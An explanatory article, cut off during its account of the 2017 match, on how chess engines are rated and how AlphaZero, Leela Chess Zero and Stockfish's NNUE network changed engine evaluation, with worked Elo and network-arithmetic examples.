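# Neural network evaluation and the chess engine rating record: did AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and NNUE break the trend?

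## How is a chess engine's strength rated?

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Engines overtook the best human players in the 2000s, and since then people have measured their progress mainly by making them play one another. Between 2017 and 2020, the strongest engines switched from judging positions by handwritten rules to using a neural network, a mathematical function fitted to a very large number of example positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero came first, followed by the volunteer project Leela Chess Zero. Then Stockfish, a free engine with a large community of developers, adopted a small network called NNUE.

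Nobody disputes that the engines got stronger, but published figures for the gain from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12, the version that introduced NNUE, range from about 18 to about 168 rating points. Whether the networks broke the trend of earlier decades depends a good deal on which figure one uses, and choosing sensibly requires knowing what a rating point is and how it is calculated.

### Search and evaluation

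An engine has two main parts. The evaluation function scores a position without looking at further moves. The search works through possible moves and replies, and uses those scores to pick a move.

In a hand-crafted evaluation, programmers choose the rules and weights and then tune them by testing. The ancestor of the type is a formula that Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put forward before any machine could play a full game. The Chess Programming Wiki gives it as:

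f = 200(K − K′) + 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) − 0.5(D − D′ + S − S′ + I − I′) + 0.1(M − M′) + …

The plain letters stand for the numbers of White's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and the primed letters for Black's. D, S and I are doubled, blocked and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves. Suppose White has a king, a rook and five pawns, one of them isolated, with 20 legal moves. Black has a king, a bishop and six healthy pawns, with 12 legal moves. The kings cancel. The rook adds 5, the bishop subtracts 3, Black's extra pawn subtracts 1, the isolated pawn subtracts 0.5 and the eight extra moves add 0.8. The total is +1.3, so White is ahead by a little more than a pawn. Stockfish's old "classical" evaluation was far more elaborate, but it was also a function of chess concepts "handcrafted by experts", as its developers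 wrote when they released version 12.

White may not be able to reach a position scored at +1.3, because Black can choose moves that avoid it. Suppose White is choosing between a quiet move and an exchange of pieces. The engine finds that Black's best reply to the quiet move leaves White at +0.4. It then finds that the first reply it tries to the exchange leaves White at −0.2. The exchange is now worth at most −0.2, since Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. The engine can reject the exchange without examining Black's other replies, even if one of them leads to the +1.3 position. Alpha-beta search, which Stockfish uses, is based on skipping lines that cannot affect the choice.

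Modern engines cut far more than this rule strictly allows, by dropping or shortening lines that merely look poor. According to the Stockfish developers, version 15.1 at high depth considers on average only about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. It still evaluates millions of positions a second. An engine with a slower evaluation examines fewer positions in the same time, so it can in principle play worse even if it judges each position more accurately.

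### Elo points

The unit of strength is the Elo point. In a match a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and a player's score is the total divided by the number of games. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

and, turned round, a score E corresponds to a rating difference of

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

| Rating lead | Expected score |
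|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A score of 64% gives a ratio of 0.64/0.36, or 1.78, whose logarithm is 0.25. Multiplying that by 400 gives a rating lead of 100 points. A score of 57.5% gives a ratio of 0.575/0.425, or 1.353, whose logarithm is 0.131, so the lead is a little over 52 points.

The same arithmetic applies to real test results. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (August 2020) reports 60,000 very fast games between the network version and the classical one. The network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Counting draws as half, it scored 63.04%, which the formula converts to 92.8 points, the same figure the developers published.

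Draws can greatly shrink the rating gap between two engines. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. Hardly anyone would doubt which engine is better, yet its score is only 58.5%, a gap of about 60 points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would give a gap of about 390 points. Top engines of similar strength now draw nearly all their games from a balanced start, especially with more time or faster hardware, so a real difference in quality can barely show in their ratings.

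### What a rating list is

A rating list starts from a pool of games, often hundreds of thousands, between many engines under stated conditions. A program then finds the ratings that best fit all the results at once. The two usual programs, BayesElo and Ordo, treat draws differently. Whoever runs the list also has to make several choices beforehand, each of which can change the ratings.

The time control is the thinking time allowed, such as 40 moves in 15 minutes ("40/15") or 2 minutes plus 1 second a move ("2+1"). It has to be tied to a reference machine, because a fast computer does more in a minute than a slow one. Volunteer testers own different computers, so they adjust the time to match their machine's speed. Kirill Kryukov, who wrote the scripts behind the lists of the volunteer group CCRL, set out the early procedure on its forum. Testers ran a standard speed test with an engine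 called Crafty. If the test took 48 seconds, they played games at 40 moves in 40 minutes, and the allowance rose in proportion on slower machines, to 46 minutes for a 55-second result. The method assumes that Crafty's speed on a machine is a fair guide to every other engine's speed on it, which was reasonable when all engines ran on the same kind of processor.

Ratings also depend on the opening book, a file of opening moves from which the games start. Without one, two engines might keep playing much the same game. CCRL and CEGT, another volunteer group, both use balanced openings, according to the forum discussion *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (Wolfgang and Banks, 2024). In it, Graham Banks of CCRL explained that the many resulting draws reduce the gaps between the top ratings. Books that start one side with a clear advantage produce fewer draws and wider gaps between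 the same engines.

The anchor, which sets the overall level of the ratings, is the least visible of these choices. The Elo formula uses only the rating difference D, so adding 500 points to every engine on a list would not change any prediction. Someone therefore has to choose the level. Pohl (2026), who runs a private list, sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and rates the other engines relative to it. Pohl has renamed the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, arguing that engines this strong have no realistic human rating.

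Each rating carries an error bar, usually a 95% interval, and halving it takes roughly four times as many games. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists two engines near the top in Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces: Reckless 0.9.0 at 4101 (±8) and Stockfish 18 at 4093 (±9). Even after roughly 6,000 games each, the 8-point lead is too small to show which engine is stronger.

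The same update has a second shuffled variant, Chess324, where Stockfish 18 led Reckless by 3829 to 3822. Stockfish's rating is 264 points lower there than in the other table because the two tables come from separate pools with their own levels, not because it played worse. Only the differences within each table are meaningful. The same holds for ordinary chess. In January 2026 a forum user noticed that Stockfish 17.1 had almost 3800 points on CCRL's fast list and 3600 on its slower one, and inferred that at least one rating had to be wrong. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, replied that the lists are "two unconnected pools of players", each valid on its own, and that fast games show differences between engines more clearly.

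So a 3,650 on one list can't be compared with a 3,600 on another. Adding a constant to one list's ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the gaps between engines can also differ from list to list. In the forum thread *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, one participant put CCRL's ratings for engines of strong amateur level perhaps 200 to 250 points above CEGT's. There is no reason to expect the same difference for engines a thousand points stronger.

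Engine ratings are even harder to compare with human ratings. The chess site Lichess warns that ratings compare players only within the same pool, and humans and top engines no longer share a pool in any useful sense. To place Stockfish on the human scale, a person would need at least a handful of wins and draws against it, and the Stockfish developers consider that almost impossible.

### SSDF, CCRL and CEGT

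Three volunteer groups supply most of the long-term rating record. The oldest is the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which grew out of a 1979 magazine subscription group and published its first list in 1984, according to *SSDF* (2012), a short history on a chess blog. In its games, each program has 2 hours for the first 40 moves and then an hour for every 20 moves, which is the pace of serious human tournaments. Each program runs on its own computer and uses its own opening book. SSDF has moved to newer machines over time, and the latest listed in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) was an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 1800X.

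That slow pace limits the number of games. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), a new version of the engine Wasp entered with a rating based on its first 242 games. The SSDF has also moved the anchor of its rating scale. In the early years the group tried to keep its numbers in line with human ratings, and the Chess Programming Wiki records that it lowered the whole list by 49 points in 1985, by 23 more soon after, and by another 17 to 22 in 1986. Those reductions do not mean that the engines got weaker.

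The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) date from 2005, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. The main list gives each engine 15 minutes for 40 moves, or in some games 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. The fast list gives each engine 2 minutes plus 1 second a move. Testers scale these time limits to the speed of an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013. They now measure speed with Stockfish 10 instead of Crafty.

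CCRL's rules forbid engines from using their own opening books, limit the shared books to 12 moves a side and ban pondering, which is thinking on the opponent's time. Two engines normally play 30 games against each other, and testers avoid pairing engines more than about 400 points apart. An engine can have separate entries labelled 1CPU and 4CPU, for the number of processor threads it runs on. The speed test uses a single thread, so a 4CPU rating includes whatever the engine gains from the other three. Banks's post *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* includes a list header with totals of 1,394,344 games, 3,092 programs and 25 testers.

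Also in 2005, Heinz van Kempen founded the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT). Wolfgang and Banks mention three current CEGT lists: 40 moves in 4 minutes, 40 moves in 20 minutes, and 5 minutes plus 3 seconds a move with pondering on. As at CCRL, volunteers run the games on their own assorted machines.

### Tests against a predecessor

Developers need a different kind of measurement, one that quickly shows whether a change is an improvement. The programming guide *Proper Engine Testing* describes the usual practice of playing the new version against the old one. Stockfish does this on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. Each computer downloads the current Stockfish, the proposed version and an opening book, plays a batch of games between the two versions and sends back the results. The server stops the test once the outcome is statistically clear.

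Such tests are very precise, and the 60,000 games of August 2020 had an error of only ±2.1 points. But each test measures one pairing at one time control, usually a very fast one. A rating list gives each engine a single number that has to fit its results against many opponents, and an engine that beats its predecessor by 50 points may not do 50 points better against everyone else. Two versions of Stockfish share most of their code, so a test between them isolates the effect of a change, whereas an unrelated engine differs from both versions in many other ways.

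The Stockfish developers reported that Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over Stockfish 17, a figure that reflects the best of their results. On the independent Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates many engines on one modest desktop processor, the gain was 31, 10 and 27 points at three time controls. The developers' figure and the index measure different things, so neither can be used to correct the other.

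Release notes often also give the ratio of game pairs won to game pairs lost. A game pair is two games played from the same opening with colours reversed. Because the ratio leaves out drawn pairs, it makes an improvement look far larger than the Elo figure does. According to the Stockfish developers, Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many pairs as it loses against Stockfish 18, for a gain of up to 44 Elo points.

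### The engines in question

DeepMind presented AlphaZero in December 2017, with a match against Stockfish 8. Leela Chess Zero, an open project to reproduce AlphaZero's results on volunteers' computers, began in 2018. The Stockfish developers added NNUE to their code on 6 August 2020 and released it in Stockfish 12 on 2 September 2020. The latest release, Stockfish 19, came out on 5 September 2026.

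## What does a neural network change inside a chess engine?

Shannon's formula subtracts half a point for an isolated pawn in every position, even if the pawn is about to be captured or promoted. Stockfish's classical evaluation also had separate piece values for the middlegame and the endgame and terms for king safety and trapped pieces, but it worked on the same principle. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a linear combination, which means the engine multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

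A neural network can make the value of one feature depend on all the others. It passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes several weighted sums of its inputs, then applies a nonlinear function to each sum, for example by replacing negative sums with zero. Without this nonlinear step, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the network would be no more flexible than Shannon's formula.

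This flexibility slows the search. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero evaluate positions very slowly, but their search needs far fewer evaluations. NNUE keeps Stockfish's alpha-beta search and makes the network fast enough to run millions of times a second.

### AlphaZero's network and search

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move and a number v, its estimate of the result. A v of +1 means a certain win for the side to move, 0 a draw and −1 a certain loss. The probabilities are a first guess at which moves are worth examining.

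The input is a stack of 119 grids, each the size of the board. For each of the last eight positions, twelve grids mark where each type of piece stands and two record repetitions. Seven more hold the side to move, castling rights and move counters. No grid explicitly encodes pawn structure or king safety. The output for moves is a stack of 73 grids, which gives 64 × 73 = 4,672 combinations of a starting square and a way of moving. The engine discards the illegal moves and rescales the values for the rest. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) reports 19 residual blocks between the input and output. A residual block is a group of layers that adds its result to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

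The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The name comes from older programs that judged a position by playing random games from it. AlphaZero plays no random games. It builds a tree of positions by repeating three steps, and each repetition is called a simulation:

1. Starting from the current position, follow one move after another, using the rule below, until reaching a position that is new to the tree.
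2. Run the network once on that position to get its move probabilities and its v.
3. Go back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including v in each move's average. The sign of v flips at every step, since a good result for White is a bad one for Black.

The rule in the first step picks the move a with the largest value of Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

U(s,a) = C(s) × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

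Here s is the position. Q(s,a) is the average result so far of simulations that played a from s. P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. C(s) sets how much the search explores:

C(s) = log((1 + N(s) + c_base) / c_base) + c_init.

*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) uses 19,652 for c_base and 2.5 for c_init. With those constants, C is about 2.5 after a hundred visits and about 6.4 after a million, so exploration gets more weight as a search goes on.

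Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has visited them 100 times in all. Taking C as 2.5, the numbers might look like this:

| Move | P | Visits | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 80 | +0.20 | 0.216 | 0.416 |
| B | 0.25 | 17 | +0.10 | 0.347 | 0.447 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | −0.30 | 0.313 | 0.013 |

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation goes to B because B has had few visits relative to its probability. If B's average stays at +0.10, two more visits lower its U enough for A to have the higher total again. If those visits return higher values, B's Q rises and the search visits B more often. At the end, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In a long search, that choice depends much more on the averages than on the network's initial probabilities.

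In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, their final account of AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report that it searches 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish. They suggest that it makes up for this by concentrating on the most promising lines. AlphaZero won their matches, though the conditions caused a long argument.

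A search that concentrates on a few lines can miss the best move when the network's first guess is poor. Maharaj and colleagues tested Leela and Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's Puzzle, an endgame study in which White forces mate in 15 moves, starting with a knight check. Leela's network gave the check a probability of 7.4% and a tempting capture 15.8%. After 60 million positions, 92.5% of Leela's search had gone to the capture, and it had not found the mate. Stockfish found it in 24 minutes on an Intel Core i5. But when the researchers supplied the first move, Leela found the rest after 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million. The puzzle was composed to mislead, so it is a poor guide to overall strength, but it shows how the two searches differ.

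Silver and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for replacing alpha-beta search with Monte Carlo tree search. A network sometimes misjudges a position badly. Alpha-beta looks for the best line against the best replies, so a single large error can pass up the tree and decide the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel. The argument was plausible in 2017, when alpha-beta engines with neural networks had never matched the best hand-crafted ones. Stockfish's later success with a network inside alpha-beta search suggests that speed had been the main obstacle for those earlier engines.

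### How AlphaZero and Leela train

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random play. It then improves by repeatedly learning to predict the results of the search, which finds better moves than the network alone.

For every move of a training game the program runs 800 simulations and then picks a move at random in proportion to the visit counts. It also adds some noise to the probabilities at the current position, so that it occasionally tries moves the network rates poorly. When the game ends, each position in it has two labels. One is the final result z (+1, 0 or −1), and the other is π, the share of visits that each move received. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce

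(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the side to move went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the visit shares. In the example above, the visit shares were 80%, 17% and 3% and the network's probabilities were 70%, 25% and 5%, which makes the term 0.611. A perfect match would make it 0.585, so training pushes the network to give A a higher probability. The last term discourages very large weights.

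The improved network immediately plays the next games. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each in about nine hours. The program played 44 million games against itself on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips.

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so Leela's volunteers rebuilt the method from the published description. A central server collected their self-play games and trained the network. Maharaj and colleagues note that the project soon extended the method. It added layers that rescale each feature according to the whole board, and it gave the engine access to endgame tablebases, which hold the correct result of every position with few pieces. In 2022 the developers replaced the residual network with a transformer, which treats the board as a sequence of 64 squares and can relate any square directly to any other. Most of Leela's networks now train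 on stored data from earlier self-play runs. The engine still combines the network's move probabilities and expected result with tree search.

### NNUE: from shogi to Stockfish

Programmers had put neural networks into alpha-beta engines long before NNUE, and Silver and colleagues list several examples. NeuroChess, from 1995, won 13% of its games against the free program GNU Chess. Giraffe, from 2015, played about as well as an international master, and DeepChess reached strong grandmaster level a year later. That level was still well below the best engines, whose hand-crafted evaluations were much faster.

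The design that closed the gap came from shogi, or Japanese chess. The strongest shogi programs of the time scored a position by "three-piece relations", adding up a weight for each arrangement of a king and two other pieces on the board. Nasu (2018), in *EUNN*, explained that this method was hard to beat because a move changes only some of the arrangements, so a program can correct the old total instead of computing a new one. But the total is a linear sum, so it can't directly represent that an arrangement helps in one situation and is useless in another. Large networks of AlphaZero's kind can represent this, but they need hardware that evaluates many positions in a batch, while alpha-beta search works better with one quick evaluation at a time.

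Nasu kept the method of updating an old total and added a small neural network on top of it. Nasu chose the layer sizes so that the program would search as fast as it had with three-piece relations. The paper is a description submitted with a program for the 2018 World Computer Shogi Championship, and it contains no experiments. "NNUE" is the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" reversed.

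Shogi programmers had borrowed from Stockfish's search for years. In June 2019 Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote the shogi engine YaneuraOu, predicted that NNUE could add about 100 points to Stockfish's rating, according to an archived wiki article, *Stockfish NNUE*. Hisayori Noda, a shogi programmer who uses the name Nodchip, then ported the network to Stockfish 10 to show that it could work. The wiki article dates the port to 2019, though other accounts put it in early 2020. Chess players took notice after a forum announcement on 31 May 2020. On 19 June a guide on Isozaki's site, YaneuraOu's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), reported that the port was not yet stronger than ordinary Stockfish. By mid-July volunteers had trained networks that made it stronger, and the Stockfish developers merged the code on 6 August.

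### The first Stockfish network

NNUE describes the board twice, once from each king's point of view. Each input stands for one combination of that king's square, another piece's square, and that piece's type and owner. If White has a king on g1 and a knight on f3, the input "own king on g1, own knight on f3" is 1 in White's half. If Black's king is on g8, the same knight makes the input "own king on g8, enemy knight on f3" equal 1 in Black's half. The enemy king never appears as a piece, which is why the encoding is called HalfKP, for half king-piece.

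The 64 king squares, 64 piece squares and ten kinds of piece (five for each side) make 40,960 combinations. The port from shogi left one unused input for each king square, bringing the total to 41,024 in each half. At most 30 of these inputs are 1 at any moment and the rest are 0, because a chessboard never holds more than 30 pieces besides the kings.

| Layer | Numbers in | Numbers out | Weights | Size of each weight |
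|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, for each king | 41,024 | 256 | 10,502,144 | 16 bits |
| Second | 512 | 32 | 16,384 | 8 bits |
| Third | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 8 bits |
| Output | 32 | 1 | 32 | 8 bits |

Both halves use the same 10.5 million first-layer weights, with the board rotated for Black. The 256 results for the side to move always come first in the list of 512, so the order encodes whose turn it is. Over 99.8% of the weights are in the first layer, so the design depends on almost never computing that layer in full.

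Each input has a column of 256 weights, one for each of the 256 sums. An input of 1 adds its column to the sums and an input of 0 adds nothing, so the first layer needs no multiplication. After a move, the engine only has to correct the sums from the previous position:

new sums = old sums − columns of inputs that changed from 1 to 0 + columns of inputs that changed from 0 to 1.

Suppose White's king is on g1 and White plays a knight from f3 to e5, an empty square. In White's half, the engine subtracts the column for "own king on g1, own knight on f3" and adds the column for "own king on g1, own knight on e5". It does the same with the matching pair in Black's half. Each of the four columns has 256 numbers, so the update takes 1,024 additions and subtractions. If the knight captures a pawn on e5, the engine also subtracts the pawn's column in each half, for a total of 1,536.

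King moves take more computation because the king's square is part of every input in its own half. When White's king goes from g1 to h1, each active input in White's half switches off and another switches on in its place, so the engine has to add up a new column for every other piece on the board. Black's half doesn't change, since it has no input for White's king.

| What the engine does | Additions and subtractions |
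|---|---|
| Quiet move by any piece but the king | 1,024 |
| Capture by any piece but the king | 1,536 |
| Quiet king move, 30 other pieces on the board | 7,680 |
| Quiet king move, 8 other pieces on the board | 2,048 |
| Both halves from scratch, 30 other pieces | 15,360 |

An ordinary matrix calculation multiplies every input by every weight, even when the input is 0, and would take about 21 million multiplications for the two halves. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) gives the same proportions for the savings. Adding up only the active columns takes about a thousandth of the computation of the full calculation, and correcting the old sums takes about a tenth of that. King moves are most common in endgames, where there are fewer columns to add.

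Nearly all the inputs to the later layers can change with every move, so those layers can't use this shortcut. They are fast because they are tiny and use small whole numbers. A processor's vector instructions perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and the smaller the numbers, the more fit into one instruction. AVX2, a common set of these instructions, works on 256 bits at a time, enough for sixteen 16-bit numbers or thirty-two 8-bit ones. Correcting one column of 256 sums therefore takes 16 instructions, and the quiet knight move takes 64. Another instruction multiplies 32 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds neighbouring products. The last three layers need 17,440 multiplications, which take 545 of these instructions, plus some more to finish the sums. With the 32-bit floating-point numbers usual in neural networks, each instruction would handle only eight values, and the engine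 would need four times as many multiplying instructions.

Storing weights in 8 bits loses precision, since each weight can take only 256 values. The engine clips the outputs of the first three layers to between 0 and 127 to keep them in range. Clipping also makes the network nonlinear, so it can compute more than a weighted sum of its inputs.

The network has no input for castling rights or for whether a pawn can capture en passant. As cp4space points out, this matters less than it might, because Stockfish uses the network only at the ends of lines it has already searched deeply. Outside the network, Stockfish shrinks the score towards zero as the game approaches the 50-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw.

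### Half the speed, better judgement

In shogi the network was as fast as the evaluation it replaced. Stockfish's classical evaluation was faster to compute, so switching to a network slowed the engine more. According to cp4space, its speed fell from about 100 million to 50 million positions a second. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, ran several versions on one inexpensive desktop processor and got 7.5 million positions a second for Stockfish 11, 4.6 million for Stockfish 12 and 5.0 million for Stockfish 14. The drop from 11 to 12 is only 39%, partly because Stockfish 12 did not use the network in every position.

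Klein also writes that the search depth almost halved, but the loss of depth was much smaller than the loss of speed, because the number of positions grows exponentially with depth. The Stockfish developers' figure of 1.5 moves per half-move is for a later version, but if it is roughly right for 2020, halving the speed reduces the depth by about 1.7 half-moves (log 2 / log 1.5).

In return, the engine gets an evaluation that already reflects some search. Noda's tools created the training data by having Stockfish search each position to a moderate depth with its classical evaluation and recording the score. The network then learned to predict that score from the position alone, which is why Maharaj and colleagues call it a "search depth multiplier". If its evaluation roughly matches what a search of several half-moves would have found, the engine should play better even if it searches one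 or two half-moves less deeply. The network only approximates those searches, so the developers had to play games to find out whether the engine was stronger overall. Their 60,000 test games in August 2020 showed that it was.

Klein illustrates the better judgement with a game that AlphaZero won against Stockfish 8. In one endgame position, AlphaZero was White and a pawn down. After a few minutes of analysis, Stockfish 8 rated the position as equal and Stockfish 11 put White ahead by a quarter of a pawn. Stockfish 12 put White ahead by 1.04 pawns and Stockfish 14 by 1.12. But earlier in the game, Stockfish 12 chose the same rook move as Stockfish 8 and 11, and Stockfish 14 rated that move a serious mistake. These positions come from a game that a hand-crafted engine is known to have misjudged, so they can't show how large the improvement is in general.

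### The hybrid in Stockfish 12

At the merge the network was optional, and users had to download it separately and switch it on. Later in August the developers made Stockfish a hybrid that used the network when material was fairly balanced and the classical evaluation when one side was far ahead. An engine that is a queen up rarely needs fine positional judgement, and the faster classical evaluation leaves more time for search. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that the change made the engine up to 10% faster and added about 20 Elo points.

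The hybrid became the default before the release of Stockfish 12, which came with the network built in and still ran only on ordinary processors. The release notes attribute the jump in strength to the network and to "associated tuning of the engine as a whole". A comparison of Stockfish 12 with Stockfish 11 therefore measures the combined effect of the network, the hybrid rule, the retuning and whatever else the developers improved since version 11.

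### Training after 2020

The first Stockfish networks took much less computing power to make than AlphaZero. One or two people could make a good one in a few days, and volunteers known as gekkehenker and sergiovieri supplied the networks that the developers tested when NNUE was merged into Stockfish. Most of the computing power went into labelling the training positions, since each label required a search that evaluated thousands of other positions. There was also little theory to guide training. According to YaneuraOu, even shogi programmers with two years' experience did not know how deep the labelling searches should go, how many positions to use or what mix of openings and endgames worked best.

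The first networks learned from the scores of searches that used the hand-crafted evaluation. Once a network was stronger than that evaluation, developers could use it in the searches instead and train a better network on the new scores. This resembles AlphaZero's loop, except that AlphaZero's v learns from game results, while NNUE learned mainly from search scores. The Stockfish developers retrained the network on billions of positions for version 13, in 2021, and made the code that runs it much faster.

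For version 14, also in 2021, the source of the labels changed. Leela's developers provided billions of positions with Leela's evaluations, and the Stockfish developers combined them with billions from Stockfish. Leela's network is far too slow for Stockfish's search, but speed matters less for labelling because each position needs a label only once. A new training program that ran on graphics cards could produce a good network within hours.

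The network also grew. The Chess Programming Wiki gives Stockfish 14 45,056 inputs for each side and 520 sums instead of 256. The encoding now included the kings among the pieces, so a king move also changed two inputs in the opponent's half. The later layers came in eight versions, and the engine picked one by the number of pieces left, so the network could evaluate openings and endgames differently. An undated source file from a later version, Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, sets the number of first-layer sums to 3,072. At that size a quiet move takes 12,288 additions and subtractions, twelve times as many as in 2020. The work per move grows only in proportion to the number of sums, because the engine still corrects just a few columns.

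### The end of the hand-crafted evaluation

The network in Stockfish 14 was already better at evaluating positions with large material imbalances, for which the hybrid had kept the classical evaluation. The developers deleted the classical evaluation from the code in July 2023, and Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first release without it. That version also added a second, smaller network to quickly score positions where one side was clearly winning, as the classical evaluation had done.

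Stockfish 18, from January 2026, added a new kind of input. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), a test record for one development version, dates the change to 12 November 2025. HalfKP relates each piece to a king but never directly to another piece, so the small later layers have to compute from the sums whether a bishop is attacking a rook. Each new "threat input" represents a pair of pieces on particular squares, one threatening the other, and supplies that information directly to the first layer. But a single move can start or end several threats, so the engine has more columns to correct. The developers trained this network on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated.

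For Stockfish 19, the developers removed redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. They also dropped the small second network because it scored some of its positions inaccurately, so a single network now scores all positions. The training program now simulates the rounding to small whole numbers that Nasu's design requires, so that the network can compensate for the lost precision.

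According to the Stockfish developers, the training set has grown to hundreds of billions of positions, and a strong Leela network has rescored all of them. Stockfish's alpha-beta search now evaluates positions with a small, fast network that approximates a large one of AlphaZero's type. Stockfish's rating gains from version 14 onwards are therefore due in part to both Leela's training and the NNUE design.

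## How strong were AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero next to the best conventional engines?

AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 by about 100 Elo points in a match that DeepMind reported in December 2017, and by about 52 in a larger and fairer match reported a year later. Those margins are comparable to Stockfish's own progress with a hand-crafted evaluation, which was about 84 points on CCRL's 40/15 list in the two years between versions 8 and 10. DeepMind never let anyone else test AlphaZero, so most of the independent evidence about this type of engine comes from Leela. Leela drew level with Stockfish in early 2019 and stayed roughly level until Stockfish added a neural network in August 2020.

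### The first match

DeepMind chose Stockfish as the opponent because it had won the 2016 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament in which engines play long games on powerful hardware. The match had 100 games, all from the normal starting position. Each engine had a fixed one minute per move and could not search during its opponent's turn. Stockfish 8 ran on 64 threads with a 1 GB hash table, which stores results from positions already searched so that the engine can reuse them. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four of Google's specialized chips. At the speeds Silver and colleagues reported in 2017, AlphaZero examined about 4.8 million positions per move and Stockfish about 4.2 billion.

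AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64% or a lead of 100 Elo points. Nearly all the wins came as White, where it won 25 games and drew 25. Taken alone, those games would give it a lead of about 191 points. As Black it won 3 and drew 47, which would give it a lead of about 21.

DeepMind also played twelve 100-game matches that started from the most popular human openings. AlphaZero won 290 of these games, drew 886 and lost 24, for a lead of about 78 rating points. It could therefore lose when it had to start from positions it might not have chosen. The 2017 paper does not give the time control for these games, so they are weaker evidence than 1,200 games would otherwise be.

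The games impressed strong players at least as much as the score did. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave noticed that Stockfish often evaluated its position as fine for some 20 moves while AlphaZero was already winning. DeepMind's 2018 blog post *AlphaZero* quotes a similar remark by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had studied thousands of the program's games. Sadler found that traditional engines make few obvious mistakes but can drift in positions with nothing concrete to calculate.

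### What the critics said

Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* quotes Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who called the match results "not particularly meaningful". Romstad complained that the version of Stockfish was a year old and ran on far more threads than anyone had properly tested, with a hash table much too small for that many threads. He said the fixed minute per move also made Stockfish's time management useless, although the developers had put a lot of work into having it recognize critical moments and spend longer on them. He expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions.

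Romstad also thought AlphaZero could have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it, and called the contest a comparison of "apples to orangutans" because the two programs ran on such different hardware. Other critics, including Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, objected that Stockfish had no opening book.

Simple arithmetic made the complaint about memory plausible. A contributor to the forum thread *Alpha Zero* assumed that each stored position takes 8 bytes, so 1 GB holds about 128 million positions. Stockfish was searching about 70 million positions a second. Even if it stored only a tenth of them, it would fill 1 GB in about 18 seconds, less than a third of the time it had for each move. The same contributor guessed that the shortage weakened Stockfish, but by less than its losing margin.

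Lejeune estimated in *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* that four such handicaps together made a difference of about 100 points, which would account for the whole result. In the same thread, H. G. Muller, another forum member, asked whether anyone had measured the effect of a larger hash table, and how much AlphaZero would gain from an opening book, since it had also played without one.

Laskos, in *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*, measured the effect of a small hash table on a home computer. Two copies of Stockfish played each other at 3 seconds a move on one thread, one with a 128 MB hash table and the other with 1 MB. Laskos chose this ratio because Stockfish had 1 GB in DeepMind's match and he thought 128 GB was the right size. In 1,000 games the copy with more memory won 189, drew 745 and lost 66, a gain of 43 Elo points. Laskos expected a smaller effect in the real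 match, because extra resources help less at longer time controls. Lejeune replied that the effect could also be larger, because Stockfish's threads exchange information through the hash table, so a shortage of memory hurts more with 64 threads.

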